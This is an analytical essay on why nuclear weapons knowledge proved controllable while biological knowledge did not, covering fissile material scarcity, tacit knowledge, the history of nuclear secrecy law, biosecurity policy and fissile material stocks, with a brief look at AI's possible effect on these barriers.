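# Why nuclear knowledge proved controllable while biological knowledge did not

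## What it means to control weapons knowledge

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member except five recognised nuclear powers to renounce nuclear weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for all its members.

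More than eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, nine states have the bomb, and much of what they know about building it is still secret. By contrast, most of the knowledge behind biological weapons is ordinary microbiology and genetics, which universities teach and companies use every day. The comparison is old, but AI models can now explain and apply a great deal of technical knowledge, so it matters how much of the barrier to nuclear weapons was knowledge and how much was something else.

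### What each weapon requires

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), a workable design, and manufacture precise enough for the design to work. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, judged that getting the material was the greatest single obstacle for most countries that might want the bomb. It considered design a lesser barrier. The nuclear states kept the details and the lessons of decades of testing classified, but the basic mechanisms were widely known, and a determined state could reconstruct much of the rest with time and money. A programme that gets most of the way still has no weapon, because there is no nuclear explosion unless enough material comes together quickly and precisely enough.

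A biological weapon needs an agent (the organism or toxin), a way of producing it, and a means of delivery. The early steps are easier. The Office of Technology Assessment found that agents, trained microbiologists and published production methods were all widely available, and that the main difficulty was keeping an agent potent through storage, delivery and release. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses this gap between an agent and a weapon in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Each stage requires different skills and creates new chances for contamination, and both the American and the Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not overcome. Elisa Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, a comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology, also holds that producing and disseminating a weapons-grade agent is much harder than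 people generally believe. It is therefore doubtful that making a biological weapon is easier than making a nuclear one over the whole process, even though the first steps are.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon is explicit, meaning that people can write it down and pass it on as text, data or drawings. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from one another and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gives the standard example of a person who can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how he keeps his balance, and who may even have the wrong theory of it. Similarly, medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought that knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

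The line between tacit and explicit knowledge can move. Polanyi accepted that studying a skilled person can reveal some of the movements involved, and that this may help in training. But he denied that these movements add up to the skill, because the learner must still discover the knack of combining them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the idea from individuals to groups. A team that has worked together for years holds knowledge that no single member has, and that knowledge tends to be lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's working habits also affect whether an experiment succeeds.

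The usual instruments of secrecy, such as classification and limits on publication, act on explicit knowledge. To keep tacit knowledge, a government has to retain the people who have it. Scholars disagree about whether AI makes tacit knowledge less of a barrier. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that AI may lower the tacit barriers to designing and making a nuclear weapon by guiding less experienced staff through the steps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing about biology, counters this kind of argument by saying that a model's instructions are only more explicit knowledge, and that a novice cannot tell good instructions from bad.

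Part of this dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Revill and Jefferson, who study its place in bioweapons programmes, call the concept somewhat slippery and think that information technology has already eroded parts of it. A model trained on enough text may well supply tips that nobody happened to write down, but text alone will not supply trained hands or the habits of a team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines tacit knowledge broadly, which makes the sceptical conclusion rather easy to reach. Only observation of people at work can show how much of the barrier comes from unwritten tips and how much from skills and team habits.

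### Three tests of control

People who say that nuclear knowledge "proved controllable" may have any of several things in mind. Three tests separate them:

- **Information:** did those who had the information keep it from outsiders?
- **Spread:** did the capability to build the weapon stay with few actors?
- **Use:** did anyone outside that circle use the weapon?

Nuclear information was only partly controlled. In *Genetically Engineered Bioweapons*, a chapter based on remarks he gave in 2002, David Kay, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, says that all the essential science of first-generation nuclear weapons was in the open literature by the mid-1950s, and that of thermonuclear weapons, which add fusion, by the mid-1960s. Engineering techniques and know-how stayed secret, and Kay considers the most important of these secrets to be how to scale down the plant that makes fissile material.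 Biological information was not controlled in this sense, mainly because nobody seriously tried to keep the underlying science from the public, though states did hide their own weapons programmes.

The result for the spread of nuclear weapons is much clearer. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. South Africa built a few weapons and later dismantled them, so ten states have made the bomb.

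How many states have a biological weapons capability depends on what counts as one. Laboratories all over the world can grow and alter dangerous organisms, but far fewer states have had weapons programmes. Over the past century some two dozen had, probably had or possibly had one, and most of these programmes were small and unsophisticated. A briefing by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), at the US National Defense University, noted that there was no public reporting of any country then maintaining a large one. However, the US government assesses that North Korea runs a dedicated national programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). There may therefore be no more states with finished biological weapons than with nuclear weapons, but unlike in the nuclear case, nobody outside those governments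 can count them with any confidence.

The nuclear record is cleanest on use. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other state had any, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Biological weapons have a longer and less clear history. Germany used them covertly in the First World War, and Japan used them against China in the Second. The Center's briefing describes known use since 1945 as very limited. UNODA's *Biological weapons*, the UN disarmament office's introduction to the subject, notes that individuals and groups have also tried to use them. Examples include the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

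The harm from such attempts has been small. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 review that listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death, and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. Of those 42, only the anthrax letters killed anyone, causing five deaths. Many of the others were hoaxes or threats. A broader count, *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors*, lists 123 events involving biological agents and 18 involving nuclear ones between 1990 and 2020, though none of the 18 was a nuclear explosion.

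So biology fails the use test, but by less than its openness would suggest. One reason may be that few people wanted to try. There is relatively little evidence of terrorist interest in biological agents, according to the Center's briefing, and lack of interest would keep a weapon from being used even if nobody controlled it. The two fields differ most in who holds the underlying science and who could begin work on a weapon, and much less in how many people outsiders have killed.

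### Three explanations and only two cases

Writers usually offer three reasons for the difference. One is that the state kept nuclear weapons research secret from the start. The research began inside a wartime government project, and American law later made such information secret from the moment it exists, under the category Restricted Data. Biology developed openly, and its military uses were an afterthought to medicine and agriculture.

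Another reason is that every nuclear weapon requires fissile material. This material is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce item or step that no builder can avoid and that others can watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of it in civilian facilities. Allison and Herzog explain that monitors have concentrated on its production because a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory, where outsiders would struggle to see anything. Biology has no such chokepoint. Harris counted more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and nine categories of equipment, on the control lists of the Australia Group, whose member states coordinate their export rules, and expected synthetic biology to keep adding to the number of possible agents.

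The remaining explanation is that the people who knew how to build nuclear weapons formed a small, vetted community. They worked mostly in a handful of government laboratories, and the government decided who could join them. Biologists work in universities, hospitals, companies and private laboratories in nearly every country, and no single authority decides who can enter the field.

Secrecy, vetting and scarce material are all plausible explanations for why nuclear weapons could be controlled. Secrecy would deny outsiders the explicit knowledge, vetting would keep the tacit knowledge among people the state had chosen, and scarce material would stop even a group that had both kinds of knowledge. A technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire should therefore matter a great deal if control depended on secrecy or vetting, and much less if it depended on scarce material.

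The bare comparison cannot say which it was. There are two cases. In one, all three features are present and the weapon stayed with few states; in the other, all three are absent and the science spread everywhere. Any one of the features would account for that pattern, and so would any pair or the full set, which makes seven possible answers that fit the facts equally well. Kay's chapter makes matters worse, because he lists eight features behind nuclear control:

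- birth in war and secrecy
- government money
- the dominance of national security concerns
- work in government facilities
- the fear that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki
- research that was large, expensive and visible
- few benefits for the general public
- the slow pace of scientific communication at the time

He thinks the last of these the most important, and it is not among the usual three at all.

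The features are also linked. Making fissile material took huge plants that only governments would pay for, and a government that pays for everything can decide who works there and what they publish. Kay says federal control would not have been possible if scientists had had other sources of funding. If that is right, secrecy and vetting may owe much of their success to the cost of the material, and it makes little sense to ask what each feature contributed alone.

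Demand also matters. Harris counted fifteen countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, at a time when nine had nuclear weapons. Some states that could make fissile material evidently chose not to make bombs. Security guarantees, treaties and lack of interest may explain part of the result that the three explanations are meant to account for.

A third technology helps distinguish the three explanations only if they predict different outcomes for it. Harris adds information technology, which began largely in civilian use, needs no special material and is open to anyone with a computer. Governments have found cyber weapons nearly impossible to control, much as all three explanations would predict. Because the features are again all missing together, the case does not show which of them matters.

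Further progress requires evidence in which the three features vary separately. Legal and archival records can date the release of particular information, so researchers can check whether new nuclear states followed. Counts of material and of trained people show how scarce each was. In some experiments, people without access to secrets tried to reproduce the work from open sources, which isolates the effect of classification on explicit knowledge. Histories of weapons programmes include some that had documents and samples but lacked the skill to use them. Tests of AI models change how easily a person can get information and advice without changing the supply of fissile material. Researchers can use formal models to work out what follows from an assumption about detection or technical progress, but not to show that the assumption is true. The most informative cases are technologies that had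 only one or two of the three features, such as a secret technology that needed no rare material, or one that needed a scarce material but relied on public science.

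## How nuclear research became secret and biology stayed open

University physicists first tried to keep nuclear research secret early in 1939, when the US government had no interest in secrecy. That attempt failed, and the research stayed open for about eighteen months. This contradicts the nuclear half of the usual account, which holds that nuclear research was secret from the start because the state ran it, and that biology stayed open because the state did not.

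### The physicists censor themselves

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had expected something like this since 1933. In Britain he had patented his ideas about chain reactions, persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues correctly thought his mechanism unworkable, and they found secrecy alien to science. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard proposed secrecy again in New York.

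Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. By the middle of March 1939, the two men and their co-workers had detected neutrons coming from split uranium, and German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a scheme to physicists elsewhere. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual to establish the date of discovery, but editors would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised support.

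The scheme broke down in Paris. Frédéric Joliot's group had found the same neutrons and already published. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that two refugees loosely attached to Columbia could hold everyone to an unprecedented pact. The French might lose the credit and the funding to develop nuclear power if they kept quiet and others did not. They also thought, wrongly, that an American press release had already revealed the main result. Early in April Joliot cabled that he would publish, and Columbia then released its own papers. Later that month the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. Weart concludes that this helped set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

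Szilard's second attempt at secrecy went better, though the government still left censorship to the scientists. At a meeting of the federal uranium committee in April 1940, a US Navy admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard had already held back one of his own papers on reactors. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor, but he complied when the senior physicist who administered the Columbia group asked too. Then in June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published a result that pointed towards plutonium. British scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used a committee of the National Research Council to review every American paper on fission before publication. Within weeks the censorship was complete.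 Breit had told journal editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. In March 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* sent a group of them for publication, warning of possible criticism in a letter quoted by APS News (2024).

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that this silence mattered. German scientists measured carbon, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) presents this as an immediate effect of the American ban. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and his caution seems right, because the Germans' error was their own and the American paper would only have given them a reason to check it. The silence also kept the result from the British, who followed French refugees in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. But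 it was noticed in the Soviet Union, where, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a physicist saw how few articles on the nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

### Compartments and the Smyth Report

The government became involved in June 1940, when President Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee to bring civilian scientists into weapons work. Its leaders needed to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets, so they adopted compartmentalization, under which each person received only the classified information his own task required. Quist points out that scientists had this rule in place well before the Army took over the bomb project in 1942, although soldiers usually get the blame for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran what became the Manhattan Project, enforced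 it much more strictly. His staff split up plant blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers so that outsiders could not work out their purpose. For the first time in the United States, such controls covered employees of private companies and universities as well as soldiers and civil servants.

Dividing the work into compartments slowed it. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that without compartments, Americans would have realised in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium for a bomb, and would probably have had one before the invasion of Europe. He had fought the rules for years, and nobody can test his claim. The case of the Naval Research Laboratory is better documented. It had a pilot plant for enriching uranium, which Groves knew about in December 1942, but the project did not adopt the method until 1944.

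The compartments also hid the project less well from physicists than from the public. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told the same senators he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what the laboratory was doing. They had kept quiet because they thought they should. Soviet spies had also got inside the laboratory.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It even described the physicists' failed pact of 1939. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that both the people who wanted to tell the public as much as possible and those who wanted to tell it as little as possible had favoured publication. The security officials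 reasoned that too many people knew too much for complete silence to last, and that an official account would limit what anyone else could say. In his foreword, Groves threatened to use the Espionage Act against anyone who disclosed more.

Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer, which the historian Alex Wellerstein excerpted in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), show what the report could include. The basic nuclear physics could stay, but the work on assembling the weapon had to go, as did the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves justified the last of these cuts by saying that an average scientist could hardly do such work without supplies and materials he could not get. Groves thus released what a competent outsider could work out, but withheld what a person could learn only by handling the material. The plutonium works at Hanford, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources,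 got two paragraphs. Groves also wanted more people named, because he feared that scientists who felt slighted would give away secrets while claiming credit.

It is uncertain how much the report helped other countries. Soviet weapons scientists read it, and a Russian edition was available by late 1946 (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). Smyth thought that neither his report nor the spies had mattered much compared with the facts that physicists everywhere had known the basic principles by 1940 and that Hiroshima had shown a bomb would work. He added that the Soviet Union had quickly built a hydrogen bomb even though the United States had released no official information on it. Smyth was defending his own work, but he conceded that continued secrecy might have delayed others by a few months, or even a year or two.

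### Restricted Data

Many of the project's scientists argued after the war that there was no secret left to keep and that controls on information would mostly hurt American science. Oppenheimer wanted to control nuclear materials more than documents. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act in December 1945. It was close to the scientists' position, since it would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only related technical information.

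A problem of definition and a spy scandal changed the bill. A witness told the Senate committee that basic science and practical know-how ran into one another and would be very difficult to separate. Early in 1946, while the committee was at work, Groves leaked news of a Soviet espionage ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), reviewing Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, repeats the book's point that the legal category might never have existed without this leak. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that about three people probably wrote and checked the clause that created the category.

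The Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with all data on producing fissile material or using it for power. Only people with a security clearance could have access, and the penalties for mishandling the data included death. Unlike an ordinary document, which becomes secret only when an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, and an official can only release it. The definition also applies regardless of who produced the data. Galison points out that a person without clearance who writes down a new idea for an atomic weapon cannot lawfully possess the page.

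It was unclear whether Congress meant the law to cover private citizens, and a case had already arisen. In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and had no secrecy obligations to the bomb project, gave one another seminars on how the bomb worked. They turned the seminars into a book, using pre-war papers and the Smyth Report, and sent it to a publisher early in 1946. One chapter of the book outlined a method of setting off the bomb so secret that officials avoided even the word for it. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses archival records to give the government's side of the story.

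The reviewers at Los Alamos immediately realized that telling the authors which sentences to remove would confirm that those sentences were right. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's new director, urged the War Department to say that the project had not done this work and to make no further comment. Groves insisted on the cut, and the authors agreed. After more than a year of further argument with the new Atomic Energy Commission, the book came out in late 1948 without the section, and apparently nobody reviewed it. The government declassified the idea in 1951, after the Soviet Union had mastered it, because prosecutors needed it as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

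Bradbury's silence became the usual policy, and it worked for thirty years because hardly anyone challenged it. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which campaigned against secrecy, voluntarily limited what it published on the same subject. In the 1960s, four companies that had begun private research on enriching uranium stopped when the Commission asked them to, without testing in court whether they had to comply.

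At the same time, officials were releasing a great deal of nuclear information. President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and American companies wanted to build power reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the "born secret" rule but made it easier to release information. The Commission could now release data that posed no "undue risk" to national security, whereas the old Act had allowed release only if it would not adversely affect national security. The new Act also required the Commission to keep reviewing the data it held.

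Quist sees a deeper change in the policy on reactors. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping a country build reactors meant helping it towards a bomb. In 1954 it accepted that risk and relied on inspection to catch any diversion of material. The United States thus loosened its control of explicit knowledge and relied more on the chokepoint. By then it had little left to protect in some areas. Galison lists what officials released about one enrichment method between 1946 and 1952. By the end, they were publishing the engineering designs and performance of single units, and withholding mainly the fact that those units belonged to the production plant.

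### The *Progressive* case

The physicist Hans Bethe held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets but that the hydrogen bomb did (quoted from Wellerstein's book in Secrecy News, 2021). The only court case in which a publisher resisted the government over Restricted Data concerned the hydrogen bomb secret, so it tested the law where the government's claim was strongest.

In the 1970s, students such as John Aristotle Phillips had designed bombs on paper and agreed to withhold details. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and anti-nuclear activist with little training in physics, would not do so because he wanted to show that the secrecy protected the weapons establishment from public debate. He had no clearance and worked from encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the main idea of the hydrogen bomb with Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. He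 also interviewed weapons scientists, who, according to The Christian Science Monitor, did not suspect what he was putting together. He used this material to produce an article with drawings for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin.

In early 1979 a government delegation told the magazine's editors that the article contained Restricted Data. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Erwin Knoll, the editor, replied that he could hardly believe a writer with Morland's limited background had uncovered such an important secret. The officials offered to rewrite the article without the restricted material, but the magazine refused. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication.

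The government could not deny that much of the material was public. Its lawyers argued that the danger came from combining ideas that nobody had published together before, and that one writer's success in assembling them did not mean they were available to everyone. The Secretaries of State and Defense warned that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. Morland's side answered that he had used only what any diligent person could find.

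Warren sided with the government. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by avoiding approaches that wouldn't work. He granted a preliminary injunction in late March because he thought that wrongly allowing publication, which might contribute to nuclear war, would be far worse than the damage to free speech from wrongly silencing the magazine. American courts had rarely stopped a publication from printing something.

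The argument about combination is reasonable. Finding the few true statements among many false ones and seeing how they fit together can be most of the work in research. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same secret guide from which different officials had deleted different passages, and by comparing them he could sometimes read the full text. But the argument would let the government claim as secret almost any good synthesis of public sources. By suing, the government also revived Bradbury's old difficulty in a worse form, because it told the world that an amateur's drawings were close to the truth.

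The case failed within six months. While the magazine appealed, other people searched for the same information and found it, some of it in reports that the government had declassified by mistake and left on open library shelves at Los Alamos. The appeal judges doubted that work drawn from readily available sources could count as secret. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that set out much of what Morland had written. The government then declared the case moot, and the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed it on 1 October. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

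Because the government withdrew, no higher court ever ruled on whether "born secret" can bind a private citizen. Wellerstein thinks the episode showed how shaky the legal foundations were. Officials have since been careful. *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that when the physicist Kenneth Ford published a history of the hydrogen bomb in 2015, Energy Department reviewers asked him for extensive cuts but did not try to compel him or stop the book. The department did not give up the power, though, and in 2001 it declared that privately developed information on a laser method of enrichment was Restricted Data. The law therefore still constrains companies, which need licences and customers, but it is much weaker against a writer willing to go to court.

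### Biology keeps its secrets separate

Biology had secret state programmes too. The American one was centred on Fort Detrick in Maryland until President Nixon ended offensive work, and the Soviet Union ran a very large one for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. These programmes kept their own results secret, but the rest of the field stayed open. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found that the American weapons programme had supplied only a small part of the federal money for basic biology, and that its secrecy had cut it off from other biologists. Most of the money came from the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and industry, none of which had any reason to hide what they paid for.

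Biology's closest equivalent to the physicists' pact came in 1974, when a group of American researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under containment matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into guidelines the next year.

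Asilomar shows that biologists could restrain themselves without the fear of a war. But they restricted experiments rather than publication, which Szilard had restricted. They feared accidents, and preventing accidents requires everyone to know what is dangerous. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, so the meeting never had to consider how to handle a result that was safe to produce but risky to publish. Soviet scientists, whose new secret programme was already under way, continued the kind of experiments that others had paused.

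National policy then moved towards openness, for reasons that had little to do with biology. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to restrict scientific communication in several fields to keep technology from the Soviet Union. Universities objected, and in 1982 a panel chaired by Dale Corson argued that free exchange let scientists check and build on one another's work. This led to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which Reagan issued in 1985. It provides that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. To restrict such research, the government must formally classify it, unless a statute allows lesser restrictions.

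That exception did not change the Atomic Energy Act, so an idea for a nuclear weapon was still secret from the moment someone had it. A discovery about a virus in a university laboratory was public unless an official had classified the work beforehand, which the government could do by writing secrecy into the grant. The government had no way to classify a privately funded discovery except through a secrecy order on a patent application.

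The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters reopened the question. Congress tightened control over select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US laboratories may hold only with government approval, and President Bush gave the health and agriculture departments the power to classify documents. Some people proposed going further and treating sensitive biology as secret. The National Academies committee considered the nuclear system as a model and advised against it, on several grounds:

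- Making a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and industrial plant, which so far only states have managed. Many ordinary laboratories can produce enough of a pathogen to do harm.
- Civilian and military nuclear work are many steps apart. In biology the same basic science serves medicine and weapons, and no bright line divides defensive from offensive use.
- Biology is far too large to screen. The American Society for Microbiology alone published about 6,000 papers a year in 11 journals, and by some estimates the life sciences had 10,000 to 20,000 journals worldwide.
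- Nuclear physicists were used to working with security agencies and largely accepted secrecy about weapons. Biologists were not, and the agencies had few ties to them.

The committee preferred to have scientists and journals police themselves, with review of a few kinds of worrying experiment and a national advisory board to guide them. This was sound advice for 2004, but the committee's reasons are less satisfactory as an explanation of why biology had stayed open, because some of them were results of that openness. Biologists lacked a habit of working with the security agencies partly because the government had never asked most of them to. Nuclear physicists had acquired that habit only about sixty years earlier, and in 1939 Fermi had found secrecy as repugnant as any biologist did in 2004. The civilian uses of biology and the ease of working with pathogens are better explanations, since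 no choice about secrecy created them.

### The influenza papers and the rules since

The new advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, faced its hardest case in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Both groups had American government funding and had submitted papers to leading journals. That December the board recommended, for the first time, that journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

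The board could only advise. The US government had funded the research as unclassified work, and under NSDD-189 it had few ways other than classification to restrict publication. The details had already gone to colleagues and reviewers, much as the Pennsylvania manuscript had in 1946. Officials looked for a workable way to give the full text only to health researchers who needed it, but did not find one. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, arguing that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, and both were in print by the end of June. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his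 paper abroad, which was probably the most forceful legal step anyone took.

Influenza researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused this kind of experiment, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. The American government likewise focused on experiments and left publication largely unrestricted. In 2012 it began requiring its agencies to review research of concern involving listed biological agents. In 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and some related threats more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. It issued a broader policy in 2024.

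In May 2025, just as that policy was taking effect, President Trump issued an executive order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write one and missed the deadline. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal money, which the older rules barely covered, and for public reporting of the work that falls under it.

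This approach is stricter than any before it, but it differs from the nuclear one. The government controls experiments through their funding and wants more public information about them. A private laboratory that obeys the law on select agents can still publish what it finds. Biologists' attitudes have not changed much. In the preface to Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), Robert Rosner reports considerable opposition among them to any limit on spreading research findings, including those that could lead to great harm.

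### State origin or choice

Much of the nuclear story could have gone differently. If Fermi rather than Szilard had written to Joliot in 1939, the pact might have held. Congress might have passed a bill that left basic science free if the Canadian spy story had broken a few months later. Wellerstein (2009) concludes more generally that ideas about what secrecy can achieve are "historically contingent, not technologically determined".

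Other fields might not have been able to adopt the same system and keep it. Quist notes in a footnote that in the early years nearly all American nuclear information was produced in government facilities, because the government owned nearly all the fissile material and controlled everything from uranium mining to finished weapons. A law that made such information secret from the moment it was created therefore applied to information that was already in government hands. The system ran into trouble when that stopped being true. Wilson notes that from the 1960s companies interested in centrifuges and laser fusion began to encounter some of the best-guarded secrets, at about the same time as activists began to search for them. The law had hardly changed, but more people outside the government now had a reason and the means to do the work.

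The government could keep its own biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick secret, but this did not restrict the science outside. A President who wanted to make microbiology "born secret" in 1946 would have had to take over hospitals, breweries and veterinary schools. Making nuclear knowledge secret was a choice, and a rather accidental one, but the government could enforce it for decades because it also held the nuclear material. It is therefore doubtful that secrecy was an independent cause of nuclear control.

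Wellerstein goes further, telling D'Agostino that access to written information, or the lack of it, usually explains neither the successes nor the failures of countries that have sought the bomb. He puts more weight on politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage. His best case for secrecy is that it makes building a bomb slower and more expensive, which gives diplomacy a chance. He calls this argument sensible but hard to support with evidence.

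The history of nuclear secrecy is hard to write because officials still withhold part of the record and have never reviewed much of the rest. In 1995 the National Research Council and the Energy Department estimated that the department held some 280 million classified pages, which Galison says its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to get through. The deleted passages that Wellerstein managed to recover were mostly dull, such as the size of a nozzle, but he cannot know whether the ones he never saw are equally dull. The Soviet record is even thinner, and Rindzevičiūtė writes that historians are still far from fully explaining how secrecy worked there.

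Even if every American file were open, a larger gap would remain, because those files record what officials hid and why they thought it mattered, but not who failed to build a weapon as a result. That evidence would be in the papers of governments and groups that tried to build one and gave up because they lacked some fact. Historians have seen few of those papers.

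## What counts of materials and people show

Fissile material and people are easier to count than secrets. Researchers can estimate how much plutonium exists and who owns it, and agencies publish figures on the people they vet. These counts rather strongly support the idea that nuclear knowledge proved controllable because the material is scarce. They give much less support to the idea that it proved controllable because the community was small and vetted, since the United States probably vets more people for nuclear work than for work with dangerous pathogens.

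### Who holds the material

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (HEU), 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment first.

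These numbers are planning conventions. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common practice of treating them as the minimum for a bomb. He points out that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often when it is already short of money, so any change is a political matter as well as a technical one.

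The world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts. The plutonium alone comes to about 71,000 significant quantities. So the material is plentiful, but few owners have it. States without nuclear weapons own about 47 tonnes of the plutonium and 4 tonnes of the HEU, less than 3% of the combined total.

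International inspectors monitor only a small part of the rest. According to IPFM's figures, about 165 tonnes of plutonium and less than 8 tonnes of HEU are under international safeguards or some other monitoring, which is less than a tenth of the whole. This includes about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but probably no longer inspects. The other nine tenths stay out of new hands because the nuclear-armed states guard them and do not want to arm anyone else. The IAEA uses its accounting mainly to check on states that have promised not to build a bomb.

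Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, or more than 5,000 significant quantities. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) records 21.7 tonnes of this, about half, in storage in Britain. In 2015 six states had civilian programmes for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and Japan was the only one without nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). Japan could therefore build a bomb and has chosen not to. Scarcity of material can explain restraint only among the many states and groups that have no such stock.

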